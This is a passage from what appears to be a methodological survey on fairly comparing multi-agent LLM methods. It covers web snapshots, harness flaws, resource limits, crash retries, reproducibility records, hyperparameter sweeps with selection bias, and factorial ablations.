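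A third question is about the richest person in the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The expected answer is Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance. On the live web, a search result named someone else, and the agent repeated that name. Another run reached the expected answer from a frozen record of only 176 characters, which puts Zhang second on a wealth ranking. A careful agent would have looked for whoever came first. UniACE marked that run correct, although the record does not support the answer.

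Freezing the web makes these tests less realistic. To build the BFCL snapshots, Zhu and colleagues collected the pages that the benchmark lists as sources, added results from their own searches and some irrelevant text, and had a language model summarise the content. The agent therefore searches a small collection built around the answers, and meets no refused requests, cookie notices or advertisements. Qwen3-30B-A3B read an average of 126,900 input tokens per task on the live web and 16,900 with snapshots.

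For BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, UniACE combined 830 existing snapshots with pages that agents running on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 had found. The resulting collection may favour models that search like those two.

Freezing could also change which method looks best. Debate may help when sources conflict, because one agent can challenge another's outdated page. If the snapshots contain only clean, consistent pages, there are fewer errors for debate to correct, and its extra calls look wasteful. Zhu and colleagues caution that their comparison does not isolate the effect of an unstable web, because the snapshots changed both what the agents could reach and how it was presented. A third condition that served the saved pages in their original form would help separate these effects.

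Snapshots are still better for comparing methods, since each method can get the same results for the same search. They can also exclude reference answers. Kapoor and colleagues' agents came across such answers online in eight AssistantBench cases, though some did not use them. Testers need the live web to find out how well a method will work in practice, preferably with the competing methods running at about the same time.

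### One flaw in every result

When every method receives the same task text, that text may include instructions that belong in a scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues give AssistantBench's advice not to guess as an example. This advice sets how cautious the agent should be, which a method's designers might reasonably want to decide for themselves.

The advice could be particularly awkward for methods that vote. Suppose one debater finds the right answer while the other two find only part of the evidence and leave their answers blank. A voting rule that counts blanks would return a blank, while one that ignores them would return the right answer. The benchmark's wording would then make success depend on a minor detail of the method.

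AssistantBench's instructions also conflicted with those of the scaffold that HAL used. Under the benchmark's instructions, an agent that can't find the information should give an empty answer. Under the scaffold's, it should write something and set a separate success field to "false". Some models, including Claude Opus 4, explained what they had been unable to find and set the field correctly. The benchmark's scoring ignored the field and counted the explanation as a wrong answer, which lowered these models' accuracy and precision even though they had tried to abstain.

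If wrong answers score lower than blank ones, every method needs that information, so deleting the advice is not always the solution. The task text could state how answers are scored and what an empty answer looks like, and leave the choice of when to abstain to each method. El Filali and Bedar describe a related fault, in which the task leaves out a file path that the grader checks. The agent then has to guess where to save its work, whichever method is being tested.

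The examples given to one τ-bench agent came from the benchmark's official code and contained test tasks. This one mistake affected every model that Kapoor and colleagues ran through the agent, so they had to rely on their general-purpose scaffold for τ-bench instead. The scores alone would not have exposed the leak, because all the models received the same examples.

They found it with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search transcripts for behaviour the tester describes. In manual checks of three such searches, 87% to 100% of Docent's flags were correct. The checks did not measure how many problems Docent missed.

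Sharing a harness makes its flaws harder to notice. When two groups write their own code and get different results, they have a reason to look for an error. If both use the same harness, they get the same wrong result and may take the agreement as confirmation. A flaw that adds five points to every method's score makes every published score wrong but preserves the gaps between methods. However, flaws rarely affect all methods equally. If test data leaked into the examples given to each method, a method that copies closely from them would gain more than one that ignores them.

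Some checks take little effort. A benchmark's reference solution should pass the benchmark's scoring rule, and El Filali and Bedar advise treating a task that nobody solves as probably broken. Testers can also score the same outputs with a second protocol and read some of the outputs on which the two protocols disagree. When they check a judge by hand, they should report its errors separately for each method. In a sample with equal numbers of answers from ten methods, the judge could get 14% of one method's answers wrong and still have an overall agreement of 98.6% if it made no mistakes on the other nine.

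## Batch runs, failed runs and the record needed to repeat them

Comparing methods takes hundreds or thousands of rollouts, and some will crash, stall or run out of memory for reasons unrelated to the method. Testers have to decide how many rollouts to run at once, what resources to give each one and what to do with those that fail. These non-algorithmic settings can change a score as much as a token limit or a scoring rule can.

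### From one configuration to a table of scores

Suppose a tester wants to compare debate with self-consistency on two models and 100 tasks, with three repetitions. The configuration might look like this:

```yaml
methods: [debate, self_consistency]
models: [model_a, model_b]
tasks: 100
repetitions: 3
max_parallel: 50
time_limit: 30 min
memory: {guaranteed: 4 GB, kill_above: 12 GB}
retry: {on: [rate_limit, lost_container], attempts: 3}
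```

A harness turns this file into results in seven steps:

1. *Expand.* Two methods, two models, 100 tasks and three repetitions make 1,200 jobs, each with its own identifier.
2. *Isolate.* Each job gets a fresh container or virtual machine with a copy of the task's files.
3. *Limit.* A counter, known as a semaphore, lets 50 jobs run at once. Another job starts whenever one finishes.
4. *Collect.* The harness logs every model call and tool call, copies out the files the agent produced and deletes the container.
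5. *Retry.* Jobs that failed for one of the listed reasons start again in a clean container.
6. *Score.* The scoring rule marks each finished job.
7. *Aggregate.* The harness averages the marks for each method and model, and adds up tokens, costs and failures.

If each job takes ten minutes, the batch takes 200 hours when the jobs run one at a time and four hours when 50 run in parallel.

For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 rollouts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per rollout. They wrote their own software to spread the tasks over hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The average cost of running one model on one benchmark ranged from $13 for ScienceAgentBench to more than $450 for Online Mind2Web. They left out Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about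 $20,000, half the cost of all the other runs combined. Newer tools are designed for still larger batches. For example, Terminal-Bench (2025) introduced Harbor partly to let developers run thousands of containers in the cloud.

A wrong setting can spoil thousands of rollouts before anyone notices. To reduce this risk, *SURE-EVAL* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026), a harness for speech and audio models, fixes the data, settings and scoring procedure and runs a small sample through every step before the full batch starts. If someone changes a setting later, even to get round an error, the results count as a new run with a new identifier. This prevents a tester from repairing one method halfway through and mixing the old and new results.

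### Memory limits

The system reserves a set amount of memory for a container and kills the container if it exceeds a memory limit. If both settings have the same value, a brief spike in memory use ends the rollout.

Anthropic's engineers noticed the effect of container resource limits when their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Their cluster killed a container as soon as it exceeded the resources listed for its task, while the leaderboard's provider tolerated short overruns.

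They then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* gives these results:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the listed amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the listed amount | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
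| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the listed amount prevented crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the rollouts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every rollout that no longer crashed had succeeded, more than two points of that gain must have another cause.

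Anthropic's explanation is that generous limits let agents use approaches that tight limits rule out. One Terminal-Bench task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of data-science packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore favours economical agents. It may also put multi-agent methods at a disadvantage if several agents run programs in the same container at once.

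The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The effect went in the same direction for other Anthropic models, but the company had not rigorously tested other developers' models.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a lower and an upper memory setting for each task, and choose the upper one so that scores at the two settings differ by no more than chance would explain. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the resource settings are known to match. This source of error is smaller within one harness because all methods get the same limits, but a tight limit can still put methods that use more memory at a disadvantage.

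Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since corrected 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks in version 2.1, including eight whose resources were too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently (Terminal-Bench, 2026). For version 4.0, they adopted Anthropic's calibration method, running the tasks with plenty of spare resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the results.

### Time limits, rate limits and parallel runs

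When runs have a time limit, an agent's results depend partly on how fast the model's provider responds. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds and added up the running time of every rollout. GPT-5.4 took 8.0 hours and Kimi K2.6 took 51.3, although both had the same tasks, scaffolds and limit of 50 steps. Kimi used about four times as many tokens, which explains some of the difference, and the rest presumably comes from slower replies. With a tight limit on total time per task, Kimi would have lost more rollouts than GPT-5.4, partly because of its provider.

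Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models rarely or never reach that limit. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did, and it used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. With such a long limit, the provider's speed has little effect on the score, but an agent stuck in a loop can run up costs for eight hours.

Providers also limit how many requests a customer can send per minute and how much it can spend per month. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default cap was $5,000 a month even at its highest spending tier, so large evaluations needed special approval. Their parallel runs quickly reached the rate limits of every provider they used.

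The number of requests sent at once depends on the method as well as the number of parallel jobs. When three debaters answer at the same time, 50 debates can send 150 requests at once, while 50 single-call jobs send 50. It is therefore safer to limit requests at the gateway, which all the methods share, than to cap parallel jobs.

If a scaffold neither retries a refused request nor reports the error, the harness receives an empty answer and marks it wrong. Kapoor and colleagues list this among the practical problems they encountered. As with invalid tool calls, the problem most affects methods that make many calls.

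*AgentCompass* classes the number of parallel jobs as an execution setting, which testers can change without invalidating earlier results, but Anthropic lists it among the factors that can affect a score. Its engineers have also seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because heavy traffic slows replies, though they have not measured this effect. AgentCompass's rule is reasonable as long as no rollout reaches its time limit and the harness recovers from every refused request. Testers can check both conditions if the logs include timeouts and refused requests.

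### Which failures to run again

A sound rule is to rerun attempts that crashed but never those that gave wrong answers. Rerunning wrong answers would raise the score of any method that sometimes succeeds. If a method has a 60% chance of solving each task and its attempts are independent, rerunning its wrong answers once would raise its expected score to 84%.

A crash here means a failure outside the method, such as a rate limit, a provider outage or a lost virtual machine. After a crash, the rollout should start again from a clean environment. Bad formatting, an endless loop or an error in the method's own code counts as a failure of the method. When AgentCompass resumes an interrupted batch, it similarly skips completed tasks and repeats only those with failures it classes as retryable. It can also sort errors by whether they came from the model, the environment or the framework.

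A harness needs a precise definition of which failures can be retried. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the intermediate scaffold retried after timeouts, rate limits and network errors, and the most elaborate one also retried after malformed output. Such retries are legitimate inside a scaffold, where they are part of the system under test and use up its budget. If the harness retried after malformed output without counting the retries against the budget, methods that produce it would get extra attempts.

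The treatment of crashes can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Debate, which needs six calls per task, and a single call each attempt 100 tasks through a provider that fails on 4% of requests, with no retries. About 22 of the debates and four of the single-call attempts crash.

| | Debate | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 65 |
| Wrong | 19 | 31 |
| Crashed | 22 | 4 |
| Score if crashes count as failures | 59.0% | 65.0% |
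| Score if crashes are left out | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| Score after rerunning the crashes | 69.0% | 67.0% |

The single call leads by six points if crashes count as failures, but debate leads by almost eight if they are left out. The last row assumes that on a second attempt debate solves ten of its 22 crashed tasks and the single call solves two of its four, which puts debate ahead by two points. If debate solved only five of the 22, it would finish at 64% and lose. The tester cannot work out from the original counts which result would occur, and so has to rerun the crashed tasks.

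Leaving out crashes tends to inflate a method's score when hard tasks crash more often than easy ones. Anthropic's results under strict enforcement are an example, since most of the crashed rollouts would have failed anyway. With a crash rate of 5.8%, leaving out the crashes would raise a score of 50% to 53.1%.

Timeouts and memory kills are harder to classify, because either the agent or the infrastructure may have caused them. Testers should choose a rule before they see the results. In the EvoX comparison, the timeout rule was enough to decide first place. One workable rule is to set generous limits, as Terminal-Bench now does, and count any run that still exceeds them as a failure of the method.

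Some tasks crash every time the harness retries them. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 the model would have solved. A report can include this range without any further runs.

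When a task fails to run for one method, testers can drop it for all of them, as in the EvoX comparison. Every method's score then covers the same tasks. But if one method often fails on long tasks, the other methods' scores lose those tasks too, and the results don't show how unreliable that method is. Reports should give the number of crashes and reruns for each method next to its score.

### What the record has to contain

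A table of scores is not enough to repeat a run. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran older HELM tests of three language models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, none of the items matched. Both runs had used the same recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the recipe selected different examples.

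On another benchmark, the official record for the Pythia model contained empty replies with scores of zero. In the new run, the model wrote replies and scored low but above zero, so the official zeros seem to come from a fault in serving the model. On a third benchmark, about 92% of the scores agreed, which fits ordinary randomness in the model's replies. The official averages alone would not have been enough to distinguish these three causes.

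For a comparison of agent methods, a published record needs at least the following:

- **Code.** The exact commit of the harness, the benchmark and every method, including any local edits.
- **Software.** The versions of all packages and the container image. The change in row order shows how an unrecorded version can alter even the choice of tasks.
- **Prompts.** The full text that reached the model, because frameworks and gateways can add to what the authors wrote.
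- **Models.** The dated model name, the provider, the settings and the date of the run. For open-weight models, the record also needs the serving program and the precision of the weights.
- **Tasks.** The identifier of every task, including those that the testers dropped and why.
- **Limits.** Time, steps, tokens, both memory settings and the retry rule.
- **Traces.** Every model call and tool call, with a label for the agent that made it, and every crashed attempt as well as the one that counted.
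- **Costs.** Input, cached and output tokens, along with the prices on that date. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release, so a figure in dollars soon goes out of date.

Full traces can reveal a benchmark's answers to anyone who collects web pages to train models. Princeton University's *HAL* therefore encrypts the traces on its website and provides a script to decrypt them. This stops automated scrapers from reading the answers, but anyone who wants them can still run the script.

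### Five formats for the record

Some harnesses record the details of a run automatically. Inspect logs the code commit, package versions, model settings and token counts, along with the messages and tool calls for every task. MASEval's reports also keep a separate history for each agent. These logs show what happened in the run rather than what the authors intended.

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless authors disclose the scaffold, which they call the harness. They propose a form for authors to fill in, the Harness Card, which has seven parts: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Its fields include the time limits for a task and for a step, the classes of error that trigger a retry, and the rules for shortening a long history.

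A card like this is quick to read and would expose many of the mismatches described in earlier sections. Zhang and colleagues want disclosure rather than one compulsory scaffold, so that developers could keep improving their own. They concede that disclosure alone may not stop people from choosing the scaffold that suits their model. The card has no separate field for memory limits, which changed Anthropic's score by six points. Readers cannot verify a card without the logs, because whoever filled it in may have overlooked a default setting.

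Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. The package has five parts: exact commits for the environment and task set; traces detailed enough to replay a run and explain its failures; an automatic classification of failures; error bars and related statistics in place of single figures; and a statement of which conditions the test covers. The first two suit any agent evaluation. The failure classes and conditions refer to world models, so a study of debate would need its own. The list omits costs and exact model names.

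Every Eval Ever is a shared format for evaluation results from many sources. Each run has a JSON file that records the model, the settings, the scores and who ran the test. An optional second file contains the individual replies or agent traces. Converters translate logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect into this format. By May 2026, the collection had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models.

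The format accepts incomplete records because a strict one would have excluded most existing results, so many entries lack details needed for comparison. Averaged over the 31 source formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature and 27% give the platform that served the model. When every entry counts equally, only 2% give the platform. Batzner and colleagues also state that the format only partly supports multi-agent tests.

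| Format | Who produces it | Main strength | Main gap for multi-agent comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | The harness, during the run | Full messages and software versions | Outside programs may need extra code to label agents |
| MASEval report | The harness, during the run | Separate history for each agent | Depends on what the adapter returns |
| Harness Card | The authors | Short summary of the scaffold's rules | No fields for memory limits, model names or costs |
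| Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package | The authors | Exact versions and full traces | Failure classes designed for world models |
| Every Eval Ever | A converter or a contributor | Results from many sources in one form | Most settings missing in practice |

These formats can work together. A harness can write the full log, authors can summarise it in a card, and a converter can send the results to the shared collection. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display such a result on a model's public page with a link to the full record. Among projects with similar aims, OpenEval arranges results by test item instead of by run, and *Evaluation Cards* describes a tool that has checked 101,843 results for gaps in reporting.

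For a method with several agents, the harness's own log is the most important of these, because researchers can write a card or a shared record from a good log later, but they can't work out from a card which debater changed its answer.

### What no record can restore

Saved outputs let testers correct the scoring without rerunning the agents. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% under HAL's automatic grading and 95.5% after manual grading corrected some errors. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has kept the files each agent produces and checked them in a separate container, so its maintainers can regrade old attempts when they fix a test.

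Users can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version number how much work an update requires. If the first number changes, they have to run the agents again, for instance because the tasks or resource limits have changed. If the second changes, they only have to mark the saved outputs again, and if the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

After a provider retires a model, testers can use saved traces to rescore its replies to the old methods' prompts or to check a port, but the traces contain no replies to the different prompts a new method sends. The only fair comparison is then to run the old and new methods on a model that is still available. Testers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by keeping a copy of the weights and the serving software. With closed models they depend on the provider, which may also change what runs behind an endpoint without notice.

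Websites and online packages change too. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with fixed container images to make it reproducible, but its agents had internet access. By version 2.1, the maintainers had found nine tasks whose external dependencies had changed. Saved copies of web pages help only when an agent visits a page that an earlier agent or the testers saved. A log also cannot recreate the traffic on a provider's servers during the run.

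Even when everything needed for a rerun is still available, it may cost too much. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tests. HAL's website lists 26,597 rollouts but no longer adds new models, so anyone who develops a method on a newer model has no HAL score to compare it with. They have to rerun the older methods themselves, but can at least learn how from a good record of the original runs.

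## Hyperparameter sweeps and ablations

Anyone who reruns an old method on a new model has to choose its adjustable settings, or hyperparameters. The published settings may have suited only the original model, but new ones produce a slightly different method. Testers can run a sweep, which tries many combinations of settings and keeps the best. They can also run ablations, which remove or replace a component to find out what it contributed. A harness makes it easy to launch both, but testers can easily misread the results.

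### What there is to adjust

Most multi-agent methods have at least these settings:

| Setting | Example | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 2, 4 or 6 debaters | Number of model calls |
| Number of rounds | 1, 2 or 3 | Model calls and the length of each history |
| Temperature | 0.5 or 1.0 | How much the agents' first answers differ |
| Prompts | How readily an agent should agree | Length and format of replies |
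| Step limit | 20 or 100 actions | Which tasks an agent has time to finish |
| Model for each role | One model plans, a cheaper one does the work | Cost, and errors when work changes hands |

Some methods have more settings than others. In MASLab, Ye and colleagues varied one setting for self-consistency (the number of answers sampled), two for debate (the number of agents and of rounds) and three for AgentVerse (the number of recruited agents, of loops and of rounds of criticism).

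Many settings are design choices. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for debate experiments with three kinds of persona, three styles of reply, four patterns of discussion and four ways of reaching a decision, for 144 combinations in total. The best choice can depend on the task. With Llama-3-8B, letting the agents talk until they agreed scored 36.0% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, compared with 31.1% for voting. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, voting scored higher, with 54.8% compared with 28.4%.

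Few researchers have explored this range. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a 2026 survey of 141 studies, found that the field has settled on one narrow design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full messages and a vote decides the outcome. According to the survey, researchers adopted this design by convention rather than because systematic comparisons favoured it.

### The size of a sweep

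Suppose a tester tries debate with 2, 4 or 6 agents, over 1, 2 or 3 rounds, at a temperature of 0.5 or 1.0. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. If each configuration runs three times on each of 100 tasks, the sweep needs 18 × 100 × 3 = 5,400 rollouts.

Each agent makes one call per round, so a rollout takes between 2 calls (two agents, one round) and 18 calls (six agents, three rounds). The average is 8, so the sweep's 5,400 rollouts take 43,200 calls. A third temperature would add 21,600 more, and a second version of the prompt would double the total.

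A debate with one round is self-consistency, because the agents answer independently and then vote, so this grid usefully includes the baseline. The two-agent debates are less useful, since any disagreement is a tie and the score then depends on the tie-breaking rule.

Becker and colleagues ran all 144 of their combinations on 100 questions each, using Llama-3.3-70B. The 14,400 debates took more than eight days on eight A100 GPUs, or about 1,580 GPU-hours. Needing that much computing time gives testers a strong reason to try only some of the possible combinations.

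### Grid, random and model-guided search

The 18 configurations above form a grid, meaning every combination of a few chosen values. A grid is easy to describe and repeat, but the number of configurations multiplies with each added setting, and only a few values of each setting are tested. For example, the 5,400 rollouts in this grid would not include any at a temperature of 0.8.

Random search draws each configuration independently from ranges the tester has announced. Eighteen draws can test 18 different temperatures, which helps when temperature matters and the other settings do not. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier work that found random search better than grid search for most search spaces. The advantage is smaller for a setting like the number of rounds, which has only a few sensible values.

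Model-guided search uses the results so far to choose the next configuration. In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model estimates each untried configuration's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. The search then tries one with a good estimated score or high uncertainty. This can find a good configuration in fewer trials, but Dodge and colleagues note that such searches are harder to run in parallel and to reproduce. They consider manual tuning the least reproducible method, because different people make different decisions.

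Language models can now tune hyperparameters. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with conventional search programs on tuning 30 machine-learning experiments. All of them started from the same baseline configuration and had the same search space and five trials. On a scale where 0 matches the baseline and 1 matches the published result, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.41 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.31. Random search scored −0.03, and TPE, a common form of Bayesian optimisation, scored −0.11.

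These results probably understate how well the conventional programs perform. Huai and colleagues scored the fifth configuration even if an earlier one was better, whereas people who use random search keep the best. Five trials also give TPE very little data. The experiments involved training models, so agents might do better or worse at tuning a debate's hyperparameters.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) lets a language-model agent consult a surrogate model before each decision. Most earlier agents of this kind worked only from text summaries of past trials, with no calibrated estimate of uncertainty.

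### Tuned methods and untuned baselines

Researchers who propose a new method usually spend weeks tuning it, then run the older methods with their published settings. If the new method performs better, the gain may come from its idea or from the tuning.

Tuning alone can produce gains as large as those many papers report. *Evolving Excellence* (2025) describes ARTEMIS, a program that searches for better prompts, tool descriptions and parameters for existing agents. ARTEMIS raised the acceptance rate of a competitive-programming agent by 13.6% and the performance of a code-optimising agent by 10.1%. A paper could have presented either tuned agent as a new method by giving it a new name and comparing it with the untuned version.

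One sentence in a prompt can sometimes change the result of a comparison. *Should we be going MAD?* (2023) tested prompts that told debating agents what percentage of the time to agree with each other. Changing this percentage improved the debate method Multi-Persona by about 15% on USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, and another debate method by about 5%. A method that beat Multi-Persona with its original prompt might have lost to it after this change.

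MASLab's comparison of two coding methods shows that the choice of model can favour the method tuned on it. Ye and colleagues ran EvoMAC and MapCoder on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP. EvoMAC did best with GPT-4o-mini, while MapCoder did best with Llama-3.3-70B, especially on MBPP. Ye and colleagues suggest that the prompts are responsible, because EvoMAC's developers had mainly built and tuned it on GPT-4o-mini.

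This explanation is plausible but untested. MapCoder's fixed sequence of steps may suit Llama better, whatever the wording of the prompts. Tuning both methods' prompts on both models with the same budget could help show which explanation is right. If EvoMAC then caught up on Llama, prompt tuning would probably explain the original gap. Either way, a paper that used only GPT-4o-mini would have reported the opposite winner from one that used only Llama.

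Tuning can also fit a method to particular tasks. With Llama-3.3-70B, the version of AFlow that MASLab lists as AFlow-Math solved 82.2% of MATH problems, more than any other general method in the comparison and 9.4 points more than a single call. Over all ten benchmarks it averaged 61.1%, the same as a single call prompted to reason step by step.

Readers can rarely tell how much tuning each compared method received. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported all the details they recommend about hyperparameter search. They also estimated how much random search it would take to match the results in two published papers. The first estimate suggested that the baselines in that paper had received too little tuning. The second was about 18 days of processor time, which the paper had not mentioned.

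### Why the best configuration looks too good

A sweep can produce an apparent winner even when the settings make no difference. Suppose all 18 debate configurations would solve 60% of tasks in the long run. In a single run on 100 tasks, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Some configurations will score above 60% by chance, and the tester will pick the one with the highest score.

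The highest of 18 independent, normally distributed scores lies on average 1.82 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore appear to score about 60 + 1.82 × 4.9 = 69%. The more configurations a tester tries, the larger the illusion:

| Configurations tried | Average score of the apparent winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 18 | 69% |
| 144 | 73% |

If a paper compares the best of 18 debate configurations with one run of an equally good baseline, debate will appear to lead by nine points on average. Using the best of three baseline configurations still leaves a false lead of almost five points.

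In practice the bias is usually smaller, because the configurations all run on the same 100 tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Their errors are correlated, so an easy set of tasks raises every score without making any one configuration stand out. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the winner scores 66% on average instead of 69%. Three repeats reduce the bias further, but they average out only the model's randomness, not the luck of which tasks the tester chose.

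In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) built an agent from five optional components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The first sweep used Llama-3.1-8B and ran all 32 combinations once on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Tools alone came first, with an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.284. When Liu repeated the most important combinations with ten random seeds, tools alone averaged 0.233.

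The ranking also changed. The combination of planning, tools, reasoning and reflection had ranked third in the first sweep, with 0.254, but averaged 0.170 over ten seeds, below the 0.177 of the agent with all five components. Selecting the top scorers cannot explain the whole drop in scores, because the full agent was not among them and also fell, from 0.210. Tools alone still beat the full agent, though the lead shrank from 0.074 to 0.056. Liu also checked that this lead remained statistically significant without the seed used in the first sweep, which matters because that seed's results had prompted the comparison.

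The standard remedy is to split the tasks. The tester chooses a configuration on the tuning tasks, then runs it once, unchanged, on test tasks that played no part in the choice. In the example above, the winner's expected score on the test tasks is 60%, however lucky it was during tuning. This works only if the tester does not choose again after seeing the test result. Similar tasks also have to stay on the same side of the split, or the tuning can fit the test tasks indirectly.

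### The expected best score after *n* trials

Readers cannot tell from a single tuned score how much searching it took. Dodge and colleagues therefore propose reporting the expected score of the best of *n* randomly chosen configurations, for every *n* up to the number tried.

The calculation uses the scores from one random search. Let F(v) be the share of tried configurations that scored *v* or less, and F⁻(v) the share that scored strictly less. The best of *n* random draws is at most *v* only if all *n* draws are, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that the best is below *v* gives the probability that it is exactly *v*. The expected best score is then

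E(best of n) = Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − F⁻(v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the different scores observed.

Suppose five random configurations of debate score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on the tuning tasks, and five of self-consistency score 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65. For debate with *n* = 2, the chance that the better of two draws scores 70 is 1 − (4/5)² = 9/25. The chances for 65, 60, 55 and 50 are 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25, so the expected best score is 64.

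| Configurations tried (*n*) | Debate | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 63.8 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 64.2 |
| 5 | 67.9 | 64.6 |

Which method is better depends on the tuning budget. Self-consistency is the better choice with one trial, and debate is better with three. Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern with two text classifiers. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and a neural network overtook it with more.

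The formula has a flaw, which Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, identified. It can draw the same configuration twice, so on average it underestimates the best score. Their corrected version counts only draws of *n* different configurations. If the *B* tried configurations are sorted from worst to best, the configuration in position *j* gets the weight

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

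where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For debate with *n* = 5, the corrected estimate is 70 instead of 67.9, while for self-consistency it is 65 instead of 64.6. The original formula penalises the method whose scores vary more, and this can change the winner. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 trials, it put the wrong neural network ahead when *n* was 20 or more.

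Even the corrected curve is only an estimate. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the same searches and got contradictory answers about whether one network ever overtakes the other. They developed confidence bands for these curves and a software library, opda, that computes them. The procedure finds upper and lower limits for F(v), then raises them to the power *n* to get limits for the best of *n*.

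None of this removes the selection bias described above, because the curve uses scores from the tuning tasks. For 18 equally good configurations, the true curve would climb from 60% to about 69%, even though no configuration is better than another. The curve also assumes independent random draws, so it does not apply to a search that chooses each trial based on earlier ones.

### Ablations

The most common ablation removes one component at a time from the full system. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system for analysing public data, with separate agents for clarifying the question, finding data, analysing it and writing the report. Its developers removed each agent in turn and had the coordinating agent take over the missing agent's work. Across five models, the versions without the analysis agent lost 76% to 100% of their comparisons with the full system. This is good evidence that the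 full system needs that agent, but it does not show how much the agent would contribute on its own.

Consider a method with a checker that flags doubtful answers and a retry step that runs only after a flag. Neither does anything without the other:

| | No retry step | Retry step |
|---|---|---|
| **No checker** | 60% | 60% |
| **Checker** | 60% | 70% |

Suppose two components add 10 points together but nothing alone. Removing either one from the full method lowers the score by 10 points, so a reader who adds the two losses would credit the components with 20 points. A researcher who starts from the plain method and adds one component at a time would see no gain from either and discard both. If two components instead do the same job, removing either one doesn't change the score, and both look useless.

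A factorial ablation avoids these errors by running every combination. The interaction between two components is

(both) − (first only) − (second only) + (neither)

which here is 70 − 60 − 60 + 60 = 10 points. If the components worked independently, it would be zero.

Liu's experiment was a full factorial, and it contains a similar case. These are the F1 scores for tools combined with reasoning, reflection or both:

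| Components | One seed | Average of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| Tools and reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| Tools, reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |

In the one-seed results, removing either reasoning or reflection from the three-component agent lowers the score by more than 0.05, so removing them one at a time would suggest that both are valuable. But removing both raises the score. The interaction is 0.126 with one seed and 0.045 over ten, so much of this pattern was probably chance. Ablations need repeated runs even more than simple comparisons do, because an interaction combines the errors of four scores.

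Liu also used the scores from all 32 combinations to compute each component's Shapley value, which is the average change in score from adding that component, across every order in which the five could be added. The values sum to the difference in score between the full agent and the bare model. On HotpotQA, the values were +0.177 for tools, +0.028 for reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Reflection had a higher value, +0.065, on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. These averages can hide a component that helps in some combinations and hurts in others.

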